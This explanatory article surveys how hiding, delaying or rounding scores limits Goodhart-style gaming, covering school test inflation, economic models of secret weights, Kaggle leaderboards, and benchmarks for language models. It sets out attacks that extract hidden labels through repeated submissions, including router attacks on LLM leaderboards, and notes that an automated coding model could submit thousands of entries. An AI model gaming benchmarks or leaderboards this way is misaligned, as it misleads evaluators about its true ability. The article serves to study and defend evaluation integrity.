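# Withholding or suspending metrics to reduce harmful optimization

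## What it means to withhold a metric, and when it should help

Withholding a metric means temporarily or permanently keeping a test, score or scoring rule from the people or machines that could otherwise work to raise the score. Schools, employers and AI developers have all tried this for much the same reason. When a reward depends on a number, the number tends to rise whether or not what it measures improves.

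American schools provided a clear case around 1990, when state and district results on standardized tests were rising faster than secure national tests could confirm. In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied a large district where much depended on one commercial test, and gave pupils two other tests of the same content. One was a standardized test that the district had used in earlier years. The researchers built the other to match the official test objective by objective, but changed the format of the questions. They calibrated it on pupils in Colorado who were equally unfamiliar with both tests. According to *The Hazards of High-Stakes Testing*, mathematics scores were eight months lower on the alternative standardized test and seven months lower on the purpose-built one. Pupils who knew the mathematics that their official scores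 implied should have lost little by switching tests, so much of the apparent progress was familiarity with one test.

Language models show a cruder version of the same thing. Their training text often includes test questions, a problem called contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined 20 benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that some models could reproduce complete questions and reference answers that they hadn't been shown during the test. When the leaked items no longer earned credit, some models' scores dropped substantially and the ranking changed.

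A metric is a number by which someone judges a system, such as a test score, a rating or a reward. Optimization pressure is how strongly and how often the system or its makers change to raise that number. Goodhart's law connects the two. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) quotes Strathern's wording of the law, which is the best known: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart, an economist, noticed that statistical relationships break down when the rules change. The social scientist Donald Campbell, who seems to have described the problem first, was more interested in how people exploit the numbers that others judge them by.

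Secrecy helps with only some of these problems. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the few tallest people alive are unlikely to be the best few players, so a coach who picks purely on height will choose badly even if no player ever learns the rule. In Manheim's other example, a teacher notices that pupils who ask questions learn more and announces marks for asking questions, so pupils start asking pointless ones. Secrecy would have helped here, because a teacher who counted questions quietly would still have had a useful sign of who was learning.

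### Six ways to withhold

The oldest method is to hide the questions. Test-takers know the subject, and usually how the test is marked, but not what will come up. In machine learning, a hidden test set contains questions or answers that developers and their models do not see. The College Board guards the questions on the SAT, the American college entrance test, but publishes the test's specifications and its studies of how well scores predict college grades. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend the same split for AI, with private content and a public design. They also note that keeping questions hidden is harder with AI, because a pupil forgets most of the test, while questions for a commercial model typically go through the developer's own service, where the developer can keep a copy.

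A second method keeps the questions the same but hides the scoring rule, so participants know what counts but not how much. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how American law schools responded when the magazine U.S. News ranked them by a published formula, which gave 40 percent of the weight to perceived quality and 25 percent to selectivity. Schools cut their full-time intake to raise the median entrance score, and created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise the employment figure. In 2010 the magazine signalled that it would disclose less of its method, though it was still printing the main weights in 2013.

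An organizer can also delay the score until participants can no longer act on it. Many machine-learning competitions show a public leaderboard while they run, then rank entrants at the end on a private leaderboard that uses separate data. Alternatively, the organizer can round the score or release it only once a month, so that participants know roughly where they stand but cannot tell whether their latest small change helped. Even when the questions are hidden, each exact score reveals a little about the test, and both methods address this weakness.

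A metric that is no longer reported is hidden from outsiders such as customers, parents and rival laboratories, but the developer may well keep computing it privately. This method therefore weakens the reward for a high score without hiding the score from the party that could raise it. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 have no published scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The most likely reason is saturation, since several models score above 90 on MMLU and the test barely separates the best of them. But a company can also leave out a score because the test costs money to run or because the result would look bad, and outsiders cannot always tell which reason applies.

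How suspicious one should be of a missing benchmark score is an open question. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) treated a benchmark as a target if a leading laboratory had published a score on it at least once, and checked its results against random splits of the benchmarks. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers were optimizing for benchmarks or reporting them selectively. That definition of a target is loose, and a null result cannot rule out that some laboratories do so, but it is a reason not to assume that every missing score conceals a failure.

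The last method is to withhold the metric from the training process. The developers may know the questions, the scoring rule and the score, but they must not let any of it feed into the process that adjusts the model. A held-out check is a test that they run only after that process has finished and whose results never go back into it. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) explains why such checks are necessary. When a developer fine-tunes a model (trains it further on a narrower set of examples) and test questions have slipped into those examples, the training error falls, benchmark accuracy rises, and every measurement available inside training looks as it would if the model had really improved. Detecting the difference requires a measurement from outside training, such as reworded versions of the test that the developers held back, or new questions written after they had finished collecting the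 training data.

### Manheim's proposals and their costs

*Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023), which expands the earlier paper on Goodhart's law, argues that secrecy should work with people only if they understand the goal. If pupils know that an exam covers chemistry, they can study chemistry without seeing the questions, and their guess about what the examiner wants will be roughly right. If they do not know the subject, secrecy gives them no reason to study anything. The case for hiding a metric is stronger when the metric has weaknesses that the designer cannot fix and participants would not guess, and stronger still when the purpose is to learn something rather than to motivate people.

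Secrecy also weakens over time, because people work out what an evaluator values by watching who gets rewarded. An evaluator who must give feedback often, or in real time, will struggle to keep the metric secret. Managers or regulators who know the metric also have a motive to help participants cheat if good results make them look good. Manheim therefore advises using a secret metric once and then replacing it, as schools do when they write new exams each year.

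Another proposal is for the evaluator to settle exactly how to score people only after seeing what they do, so that it can discount whatever somebody has obviously gamed. Truong and colleagues explain how this differs from secrecy, using an AI safety benchmark that gives letter grades. A developer can try to guess a secret threshold for an A, but there is less to guess if nobody has chosen the threshold yet. This gives evaluators discretion, which they could use to favour a friend or justify a decision already taken, and even an honest evaluator may look unfair. Feedback also arrives late, which makes it less useful. Manheim suggests limiting the evaluator's discretion in advance, for instance by publishing a list of measures and deciding afterwards only which to drop or how to weight them, and by giving that decision to an uninvolved third party. Random weights would have a similar effect,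 but would also make the scoring seem less fair.

AI benchmarks already have this trust problem. Truong and colleagues observe that a company that keeps its test private may also sell training data to the developers it ranks, and outsiders cannot check whether that data overlaps with the test questions.

Manheim's remaining proposal is sometimes not to measure at all. If a metric distorts behaviour more than it improves it, leaving that part of the work unmanaged is the better of two poor options, and a mediocre system built in haste is often worse than none. In a softer version, an organization keeps measuring but attaches no reward to the result. For example, it uses performance figures to pair struggling staff with mentors instead of to set bonuses. This is difficult to sustain. The United Kingdom introduced a phonics check to find six-year-olds at risk of reading trouble, but it soon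 became a way of grading teachers and schools. Manheim argues from examples and offers no experiment that compares a secret metric with an open one. Economists give a more precise account of when secrecy helps.

### Lazear's model of announced and secret tests

In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares exams to traffic policing. Police can watch only part of the road. Drivers who know which part slow down there and speed everywhere else. If the location is secret, drivers face a small risk of a fine on every stretch, and whether that risk slows them down depends on the size of the fine and how much they want to speed.

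The same logic applies to a course with ten topics, when the examiner can test only one and a pupil who knows that topic wins a prize worth 20. Suppose first that the pupil will learn a topic only if doing so earns more than 1 on average, enough to make up for the time and boredom. If the examiner announces the topic, the pupil learns it, wins the 20 and ignores the other nine. If the examiner keeps it secret, each topic has a one-in-ten chance of coming up, so learning it earns 20/10 = 2 on average. That is more than 1, so the pupil learns all ten.

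Now suppose learning a topic takes effort worth 3 to the pupil. If the tested topic is announced, the pupil still learns it, because it is worth 20. If it is kept secret, each topic is still worth only 2, which is less than the effort, so the pupil learns nothing.

In general, with *n* topics, a prize *P* and a cost *c* per topic, pupils learn one topic if the test is announced and *c* is less than *P*. If the test is kept secret, they learn every topic when *c* is less than *P/n* and none otherwise. Secrecy therefore spreads effort across topics when incentives are strong but eliminates it when they are weak. With a prize above 30, even the pupil with a cost of 3 would study everything. If the prize is too small, pupils study nothing, which is one way to understand why exam results in Wales suffered after the government stopped publishing school performance tables.

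Real classes contain both pupils who find learning easy and pupils who find it hard. If more than a tenth of the class finds it easy, secrecy produces more learning in total, because each of those pupils covers ten topics instead of one. But the pupils who find it hard then learn nothing, and the higher total does not make up for that if the school cares about them. Lazear concludes that the groups should be treated differently, with exact requirements for pupils who find learning hard and a vaguer standard for abler ones.

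The example also quantifies Manheim's warning that secrecy becomes less effective over time. Suppose the low-cost pupil looks through old papers and comes to suspect that a particular topic will appear. At 50 percent confidence, each of the other nine topics still has about a 5.6 percent chance of appearing and is worth about 1.1, just enough to justify learning it. Up to 55 percent, the leak does no visible harm. Beyond that, the other topics are each worth less than 1, so the pupil drops all nine, and the secret test works exactly like an announced one.

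### Hiding the weights of several measures

Lazear's examiner can test only part of the course, but Ederer and colleagues ask whether hiding anything can benefit an employer who is able to measure all of the work. In their model, an employee has two tasks and finds one easier, but the employer does not know which. For someone who prefers task 1, the burden of effort is ½(*e*₁ + λ*e*₂)², where *e*₁ and *e*₂ are the efforts on the two tasks and λ, which is at least 1, measures how much more burdensome task 2 is. The employer wants both tasks done and receives a benefit of (δ × the smaller effort + the larger effort)/(δ + 1), so when δ is high, neglecting one task hurts the employer a great deal. Pay is a weighted sum of measured performance on each task, and the measurements are noisy.

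With open weights, the employer must pay λ times as much for the task an employee finds harder to get that employee to work on both. But a contract that pays extra for task 2 is most attractive to the employee who finds task 2 easy, and that employee will take it and work only on task 2. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of open contracts of this simple kind can get both types of employee to work on both tasks, however slightly each type prefers one task to the other.

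The employer could toss a coin to set the pay rates. If it lands heads, task 1 earns the rate β and task 2 earns only a fraction *k* of it; if it lands tails, the rates swap. The employee knows these rules but has to choose how much to work on each task before the toss. Neglecting a task risks finding that it was the better-paid one, so an employee who dislikes risk will work on both. In the simplest case, where *k* is zero and the employee does some of each task, the gap between the two efforts is ln λ/(*r*β), where *r* measures the employee's dislike of risk. Doubling *r* halves the gap, but if *r* is small enough, the employee goes back to doing only the easier task.

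The insurance motive is also where the cost lies. People want compensation for bearing risk, so the employer has to pay more on average. Openness comes out ahead if any one of these is true:

- the employer already knows which task the employee finds easier;
- the employee finds both equally easy;
- the employee does not mind risk enough to hedge;
- the employer's need for balance is no stronger than the employee's preference (δ no greater than λ).

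Hiding the weights works better than revealing them when balance matters enough to the employer and at least one of three other conditions holds: the employee's private preference is slight, the employee is very averse to risk and the measurements are precise, or the noise in the two measurements is small or strongly correlated. At the extreme of each of these three conditions, the employer does almost as well as if the employee had no private information. Numerical calculations by Ederer and colleagues show the same pattern in less extreme cases.

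They also looked at an employer who picks the weights after seeing the results, without promising to toss a coin. This is close to Manheim's proposal to decide the details afterwards, and it works at least as well as the coin toss. The more an employee concentrates on one task, the less likely that task is to be the better-paid one, so the employee spreads effort more evenly and bears less risk. But this employer has no favourites and takes no bribes, and Manheim's main worries were favouritism and bribery.

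A more serious limit is that the result covers only simple pay formulas. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that if the employer could write contracts of any complexity, some open contract would always do better than the coin. Hidden weights are a substitute for a formula too complicated to write down or follow. This use still matters because most real rankings are weighted sums.

Truong and colleagues apply the result to AI, treating the benchmark's owner as the employer and the model developer as the employee. They also cite work on automated classifiers that points the other way. One study found that hiding the rule can make a classifier less accurate, particularly when its designer does not know what the people it classifies believe the rule to be. Another found that groups who pool their experience can infer a hidden rule, which puts less-connected groups at a disadvantage.

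The coin-toss argument is also hard to extend from people to machines, because it depends on a dislike of risk. A company that fears a poor showing at a product launch may well be risk-averse, but a training algorithm that maximizes average reward is not. If its operators switch at random between two scoring formulas, over many steps it will raise the average of the two, much as if they had announced that average at the start. Hidden weights might therefore change how a laboratory divides its effort, but they would not restrain the training process, which will optimize any metric that enters its reward, whether or not anyone has published the formula.

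## Delayed and coarsened scores in Kaggle competitions

Hiding the weights of a scoring formula works only on people who dislike risk, but delaying the score does not depend on their attitude to risk, because neither a person nor a training algorithm can tune a system to results that have not come out yet. Kaggle, a website that opened in 2010 and hosts prediction contests for companies and researchers, gives entrants one score immediately and withholds another until the contest ends. Researchers can use its published records to measure how much the two scores differ.

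### The public and private leaderboards

Entrants receive a training set of examples with their correct answers (labels) and a test set without labels. They submit predicted labels for the whole test set. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019) explain in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* that Kaggle mixes two groups of test examples, does not reveal which example belongs to which group, and scores every entry on both. One group is used for the public leaderboard and the other for the private leaderboard, which decides the winners. Bönisch and Losaria (2025) note in *Kaggle Chronicles* that someone who has led the public leaderboard for a month could finish last.

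Kaggle also limits how often a team can submit, and it rounds scores slightly, to five decimal places according to *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015). The submission limits also give honest teams less information about how to improve their models.

Although the public score wins no prize, *Reducing Overfitting in Challenge-Based Competitions* (Chaibub Neto, Hoff and colleagues, 2016) suggests two motives for inflating it, which are to discourage rivals from making a final entry and to work out the public labels so as to have more training data. The score can also become misleading without any cheating. A team that tries many small changes and keeps whichever ones raise its public score will gradually fit the quirks of the examples used for that score, which is called overfitting.

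Some contests freeze the ranking near the deadline. The International Collegiate Programming Contest usually stops updating its public scoreboard for the last hour, which hides rivals' progress and keeps the result in suspense. Some Kaggle competitions freeze the entries instead. In one sponsored by the trading firm Optiver, teams stopped submitting on a set date, and Kaggle then scored their models on the closing prices of hundreds of Nasdaq stocks as those prices came in. Bönisch and Losaria found that public scores had become almost perfect by the deadline, while private scores had improved only gradually. The Konwinski Prize froze models for three months and tested them on software problems that people reported on the website GitHub during that time. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), most of them Kaggle employees, recommend this design in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard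 for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, because test data that do not exist yet cannot leak.

### Why the top score is too high

The top score on a leaderboard overstates the system's true accuracy, even if nobody adjusts a model in response to a score. Suppose *N* teams submit equally good systems, each with true accuracy *p*, and the organizer measures them on *n* labels. Chance moves each score by a typical amount σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and the luckiest system ranks first. With 3,600 labels and systems that guess at random, σ is 0.83 percentage points.

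How lucky will it be? The chance that a score exceeds the truth by more than *t* times σ is very roughly e^(−*t*²/2). Among *N* systems, about one should therefore reach the value of *t* at which *N*e^(−*t*²/2) equals 1, which gives

expected top score ≈ *p* + σ√(2 ln *N*).

This formula somewhat overestimates the largest error for realistic numbers of teams. If errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest one averages 2.5σ with 100 teams and 3.2σ with 1,000. The best of 100 random guessers will therefore score about 52.1 percent on the public labels, and the best of 1,000 about 52.7 percent. On the private labels, either entry will average 50 percent. Having ten times as many teams makes little difference to this exaggeration, but having four times as many public labels halves it.

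Real teams tend to use similar software and make similar mistakes, so their luck is partly shared and the exaggeration is smaller. Allouah and Duchi (2026) prove in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that the average exaggeration is at most √(ln(2*N*)/(2*n*)), whether or not the errors are independent. For *N* = 1,000 systems and *n* = 3,600 labels, this is a modest 3.2 points, but the limit applies only to systems whose makers settled on them before seeing any scores.

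### How scores give away hidden labels

Adaptive reuse means scoring new systems on the same test data after earlier scores have influenced their design. Blum and Hardt show how misleading the scores can become with an attack that does not require looking at the data. In a slightly stronger version, an attacker submits 900 lists of coin flips to a contest that uses 3,600 of its yes-or-no labels for the public score. About half of the lists score below 50 percent. The attacker swaps yes and no in those lists, so that a score of 49.2 percent becomes 50.8. (Blum and Hardt's attacker discards them.) For each example, the attacker then predicts whatever most of the 900 lists predict. The public leaderboard shows about 65 percent for this final entry, but its true accuracy is 50 percent because it is built entirely from coin flips.

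The attack works by adding up many tiny advantages. After the inversions, a list is right about any given public label with probability ½ + 1/√(2π*n*), which is 50.7 percent when *n* is 3,600. Among *k* lists, correct votes therefore outnumber wrong ones by *k*√(2/(π*n*)) on average, or 12 votes when *k* is 900. Chance moves that margin by about √*k*, or 30 votes. The majority is right whenever the margin is positive, and a normally distributed quantity with mean 12 and standard deviation 30 is positive 65.5 percent of the time. As long as *k* is well below *n*, this simplifies to

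accuracy shown ≈ ½ + (1/π)√(*k*/*n*).

The signal grows in proportion to *k* and the noise only as √*k*, so the false gain grows as √(*k*/*n*). Quadrupling the number of entries roughly doubles the gain. If the attacker had just picked the best of the 900 lists, the leaderboard would have shown a little under 53 percent.

Rounding scores offers almost no protection. According to Blum and Hardt's theorem, the attack still works if each reported score is off by as much as 1/√*n*, which is 1.7 percentage points for 3,600 labels. Rounding to five decimal places would start to hinder the attack only with more than ten billion labels. Limiting submissions is much more effective. In the Kaggle competition that Blum and Hardt analysed, 200 teams averaged about nine submissions each, for which the formula gives a false gain of only 1.6 points. A language model that writes and tests programs in a loop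 could make thousands of submissions in a night, so the limit matters more for it than for a human team.

The 3,600 yes-or-no labels contain at most 3,600 bits of information. The exact score of a random list carries about 7 bits on average, so 900 scores could carry some 6,300 bits, more than the labels contain. The majority vote extracts this information crudely, and a cleverer attacker could extract more. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) describes repeated scoring as a slow leak. It gives the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles whose organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 private tasks by 2024.

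None of this affects the private leaderboard, as long as it uses separate examples. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) states that organizers should base the final ranking only on examples for which they have never reported a score. But a ranking that appears only at the end cannot guide anyone during the competition, and many AI benchmarks have no end date. Blum and Hardt therefore looked for a public leaderboard that stays accurate while people use it.

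### The Ladder

Their method, the Ladder, tells a team its new score only if it has clearly beaten its previous best. It uses the loss, here the share of wrong predictions, so lower is better. The organizer chooses a step size η and then proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first entry, set the team's best loss to infinity.
2. When an entry arrives, compute its loss on the public labels.
3. If that loss is below the best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η, publish it, and make it the new best.
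4. Otherwise, publish the old best again.

Suppose a team's best loss is 0.20 and the step is 0.01. An entry with a loss of 0.195 improves on this by less than the step, so the Ladder returns 0.20. An entry with a loss of 0.183 improves by more than the step, so the Ladder returns 0.18. If the team then submits an entry with a loss of 0.40, it sees 0.18 again, the same score it would see for a loss of 0.175. The majority-vote attack depends on knowing which random entries scored slightly better than chance, and the Ladder mostly withholds that information.

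The proof that this works is a count of the bits released. The loss lies between 0 and 1, and each change lowers the published figure by roughly η or more, so the figure can change only about 1/η times however many entries the team makes. To write down everything the team has learned, one need only list which entries changed the figure and what it changed to. For *k* entries this takes at most

*B* = (1/η + 2) log₂(4*k*/η) bits.

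A team with a fixed strategy for responding to scores can therefore submit at most 2^*B* different entries. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that any one entry's public loss is more than ε away from its true loss is at most 2e^(−2ε²*n*). The sum of these chances over all 2^*B* entries is small as long as ε²*n* is large compared with *B*. In that case, however cleverly the team adapts, it has too little information to find one of the rare entries whose public loss is far from its true loss.

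The total error is about η from rounding plus √(*B*/*n*) from chance. A smaller step reduces the rounding error but releases more bits, which increases the chance error. With the best step size, the published figure differs from the true loss of the team's best entry so far by at most a constant times (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), with high probability. The number of entries, *k*, appears only inside a logarithm, whereas the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √(*k*/*n*). Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

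The Ladder's guarantee is weak in practice. With 3,600 labels and 900 entries, it allows an error of about 23 percentage points even at the best step size, which is more than the 15 points that the attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The theorem establishes how the error grows, but the case for the Ladder at this scale depends on experiments.

Blum and Hardt used a version of their Ladder algorithm that calculates the required improvement from the data. It releases a new score only if an entry beats the previous best by more than *s*/√*n*, where *s* is the standard deviation of the difference in loss between the two entries across examples, and *n* is the number of examples. This corresponds roughly to a significance test at the 0.15 level, but only as a rule of thumb, because the entries depend on earlier scores and the test runs many times.

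The first experiment was an attack on 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 counted towards the public score. Under Kaggle's rule, the final entry's public score moved further from the truth as the number of submissions grew, although the entry did no better than chance on the other 8,000 labels. Blum and Hardt then strengthened the attack against the Ladder by combining only the lists that had improved the published score. The Ladder's error was still no larger than expected from the luckiest of *k* random lists. Each new record makes the next one harder to set, so *k* random lists set only about log *k* records, which leaves the attacker few lists to combine.

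The second experiment used real entries from a competition to predict the quality of photographs, with 3,600 public and 8,400 private samples. Of the 1,830 submissions, 1,785 were usable. Blum and Hardt recomputed both leaderboards with the Ladder and found almost the same rankings. In the private top ten, the entries in sixth and eighth place swapped, and in the public top ten, the entries in fifth to seventh place changed order. None of these differences was statistically significant. Of the nine entries below the public leader, only two differed significantly from it on the private data after a correction for multiple tests. This competition had little overfitting to begin with, so the result shows that the Ladder largely preserves an accurate ranking, but not how well it would prevent overfitting from distorting one.

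Chaibub Neto and colleagues found a way to beat the Ladder when labels are scarce. Their attacker submits a model for each available variable and keeps the variable that caused the last improvement in the published score. The attacker then tries adding each remaining variable to that model, and repeats the process. In a simulation with 120 samples, split into three roughly equal sets, and 1,000 variables unrelated to the outcome, ten rounds reduced the published error to about 0.4, although the expected error on fresh data was close to 1. The attack took nearly 10,000 submissions, so a limit on submissions would have stopped it. Chaibub Neto and colleagues propose publishing an average over random resamples of the test data instead of the exact score, which makes it harder to tell which variable helped.

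The reusable holdout, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies a similar idea to data analysis in general. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) uses Freedman's paradox to illustrate the problem: an analyst who picks the variables that look promising, then runs a standard significance test without accounting for that selection, will find effects in pure noise. With the reusable holdout, the analyst works freely on the training data but can consult the held-out data only through an algorithm. If the two sets give nearly the same answer, the algorithm returns the training answer, which reveals almost nothing new about the held-out data. If they disagree, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise added and counts this against a fixed limit. The held-out data therefore last longest for analysts who rarely overfit. A Kaggle organizer could not use this method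 directly, because entrants submit only predictions for the test set, so the organizer does not see how their models performed in training.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

Kaggle's records suggest that competitors rarely overfit to the public scores in practice, although the attacks show that they could. Roelofs and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. They treated the private score as an estimate of true performance because nobody had received feedback on it. In the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the two scores nearly always rose together, and the average difference in a competition was about as likely to be negative as positive.

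Five of the 34 competitions had larger gaps, but repeated scoring had little to do with them. One had an uneven data split, and the others had very small test sets, including one with only 90 public examples and one with about 4,000 recordings from just seven people. Roelofs and colleagues tentatively suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against overfitting.

The best entries, which have usually had the most feedback, showed a slightly larger gap between public and private accuracy. In a competition to predict purchases of Allstate insurance, public accuracy overstated private accuracy by about one percentage point among the top tenth of entries. That competition had 24,532 submissions and 59,657 public examples, and a single attacker with that many submissions could have gained about 20 points on a yes-or-no problem of the same size. In significance tests, large gaps were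 also more common than chance would explain, particularly among the top entries and least among each team's first attempt. This is the pattern one would expect if teams were adapting to the scores, so the effect is probably real, though small.

Bönisch and Losaria report a less reassuring figure for Kaggle as a whole, with scores typically changing by 5 to 10 percent of the range of public scores when the private ranking appeared. The two findings are compatible because Bönisch and Losaria count changes in either direction, so their average includes chance as well as overfitting. It also includes competitions in which conditions changed between the public and private data. In the M5 competition, teams forecast daily sales at Walmart, and many of the leaders multiplied their forecasts by between 1.02 and 1.05 because sales had risen in previous Junes. Sales did not follow that pattern in June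 2016. Some of the top 100 teams fell sharply, and some teams that had not used the multiplier climbed between 1,000 and 5,000 places.

Roelofs and colleagues conclude that their results cast doubt on whether limiting the reuse of test data makes machine learning more reliable. This goes too far, because Kaggle was already restricting submissions and choosing winners by a score hidden from the teams. Teams knew that fitting the public labels would not help them win, so many had good reason to avoid it. The results show that teams overfit little under this system, but not how they would behave if the public score decided the winners.

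Evidence from outside Kaggle partly answers this objection. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used to compare models for years, mostly without a final score on private data. The models' accuracy changed on the new images, but their order stayed largely the same. If years of feedback had produced mostly false progress, the most recent models should have lost their lead. Roelofs and colleagues note that new images may differ from the old ones in difficulty, so it is hard to say how much of the change in accuracy came from overfitting.

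Researchers have proposed several explanations for why overfitting is so mild:

- People may follow something like the Ladder without knowing it. Blum and Hardt observe that researchers who use a test set only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best learn no more than the Ladder would tell them.
- Models resemble one another. If 1,000 models make mostly the same mistakes, they offer far fewer than 1,000 independent chances to get lucky.
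- Ordinary developers use feedback in a more orderly way than an attacker. They change a model that already works, and do not combine hundreds of coin flips.
- Many problems have more than two possible answers. A random guess among 1,000 kinds of object is nearly always wrong, so its score reveals little about any one label.

These explanations apply to people honestly improving real models, and none of them rules out a deliberate attack. Sculley and colleagues accept that overfitting has been milder than they expected, but argue that leaks by other routes are a bigger problem. In a Kaggle competition to find alien signals in radio data, the organizers had processed the files in order of their labels, so the files' timestamps revealed the labels. In another, on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the test data. Withholding scores does not prevent either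 kind of leak.

### Leaderboards with many criteria

The Ladder's protection also depends on having only one ranking. Language-model benchmarks often report scores on many tasks, and people who care about different tasks will disagree about which model is best. Allouah and Duchi studied what happens when users can weight the tasks however they like.

In one example, three models have losses of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1) on two tasks. If both tasks count equally, the second model improves the average loss from 0.5 to 0.4, and the third changes nothing. But the third model is by far the best for someone who cares only about the second task, so a leaderboard that serves this user must report it. With one ranking, the best loss can fall by η only about 1/η times, but with *d* criteria, the number of models that can each become the best for somebody, by a fixed margin, can grow exponentially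 with *d*. Each such change reveals something about the test data, so the limit on the number of released bits becomes much looser.

The paper's main theorem gives the smallest test set that can keep track of the best model under every weighting of the criteria, for a fixed error and chance of failure. If the number of criteria is fixed, the required size grows only as the logarithm of the number of submissions, *k*. Once the number of criteria reaches some constant times log *k*, the required size grows as √*k*. Going from a thousand submissions to a million doubles the logarithm but multiplies the square root by about 32. Between these two cases, the required size grows exponentially with the number of criteria. Publishing only the name of an approximately best model, without any scores, does not avoid the √*k* growth. These results describe the worst case under the best available method.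 If a leaderboard publishes exact scores, the majority-vote attack forces the test set to grow in proportion to *k*.

Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks. HELM Capabilities covers five tasks and HELM Lite covers ten. LiveBench regularly replaces its questions, and Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard ranks models that anyone can download. The attacker took two good models with different strengths and built thousands of "routers", each of which randomly chose one of the two models for each question. The final router followed the majority vote of the routers that looked promising, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

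In one condition, the leaderboard published a router's score on every task unless an earlier entry was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. In the other, it published only new records for the overall score. The attacker made 2,048 submissions to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the others. Allouah and Duchi ran 250 trials, each with a different split of the questions into a reused set, which produced the scores, and a held-out set. They counted a false winner whenever the final router beat all the genuine models on the reused questions but not on the held-out ones. The score gap in the table is the 90th percentile, across trials, of the difference in percentage points between the published best and the held-out best.

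| Benchmark | Score gap, task scores published | Score gap, overall records only | False winners, task scores published | False winners, overall records only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100.0% | 61.2% |
| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

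The final router never came first on the held-out questions. The effect of publishing task scores was clearest on HELM Lite. When the leaderboard published them, it released results for an average of 12,964 random routers per trial. When it published only overall records, it released almost none, and the attack nearly always failed. On the other three benchmarks, about two records per trial were enough to produce a false winner more than half the time, probably in part because the test sets were small. LiveBench had only 204 reused questions.

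Requiring a clear margin, as the Ladder does, lowered the false-winner rate both when the leaderboard published task scores and when it published only the overall score, but the rate remained higher with task scores. On HELM Capabilities, with a margin of half a percentage point, it was 66.8 percent with task scores and 8.4 percent with only the overall score. Larger margins reduced the rate further, but they also hid real improvements and eventually made the published scores less accurate.

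Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development would run into this problem, since their attacker set out to exploit it and no developer builds models from random routers. But the findings of Roelofs and Recht are less reassuring here than they might seem, because they concern tests with a single main score. One possible defence is to let users rank models by only one task at a time. The required test set size then reaches the √*k* scale only when there are about as many tasks as submissions. However, someone who needs a model that is good at several tasks can no longer see which model to choose.

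## Hidden tests for closed models in ARC-AGI, FrontierMath and a Gemini pilot

Kaggle can keep its final labels on its own computers because entrants send in predictions and Kaggle scores them. People who test commercial language models can hide the answers in the same way, but they also need to hide the questions, because a developer who has the questions can pay experts to answer them and train the next model on those answers.

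Keeping a test hidden is difficult with a closed model. The developer stores the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which anyone with a copy could use to run the model) on its own servers, and outsiders can reach the model only over the internet, through an application programming interface (API). To get a score, an evaluator has to send every question to the company whose model is being tested. The evaluator could ask for the weights instead, but then the company risks losing its most valuable asset.

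Some developers do hand over their software. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, invites companies to submit face-recognition algorithms and runs them on images the companies have not seen. Truong and colleagues report that NIST often keeps the images secret even after a round of testing, but publishes its protocols and detailed results. A newer NIST programme, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, offers similar hidden-data tests to developers who volunteer their models, starting with three image-analysis tasks. Companies probably accept these terms because NIST has no competing product. Private organizations that test the largest language models have usually had to send their questions to the developers and rely on the developers' promises.

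### The hidden tasks of ARC-AGI

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced ARC-AGI in 2019 to test whether a system can work out something new. Each task in its first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, with the same unstated rule turning the first grid into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to another grid. Secrecy matters more for these puzzles than for a history exam because they need almost no outside knowledge, so someone who has already seen the solution has nothing left to work out.

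People find the ARC-AGI tasks fairly easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private tasks of the first version scored 97 and 98 percent, and together they solved every task. For the second version, between two and ten members of the public attempted each task, and at least two solved it without training.

The organizers had reported about 10,000 scores on the first version's 100 private tasks, which exposed the ranking to the same problems of repeated scoring as Kaggle's. Luck alone could have had a large effect. If 10,000 independent systems each truly solved 50 percent of such tasks, chance would typically move a score on 100 tasks by 5 percentage points, and the luckiest system would be expected to score about 69 percent. Real entries borrowed from one another and failed on many of the same puzzles, so the effect must have been smaller. But even if they were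 equivalent to only 100 independent systems, the best would still be expected to score about 62 percent. The majority-vote attack would have achieved much less here than on yes-or-no labels, because a random guess at a whole grid is almost never right.

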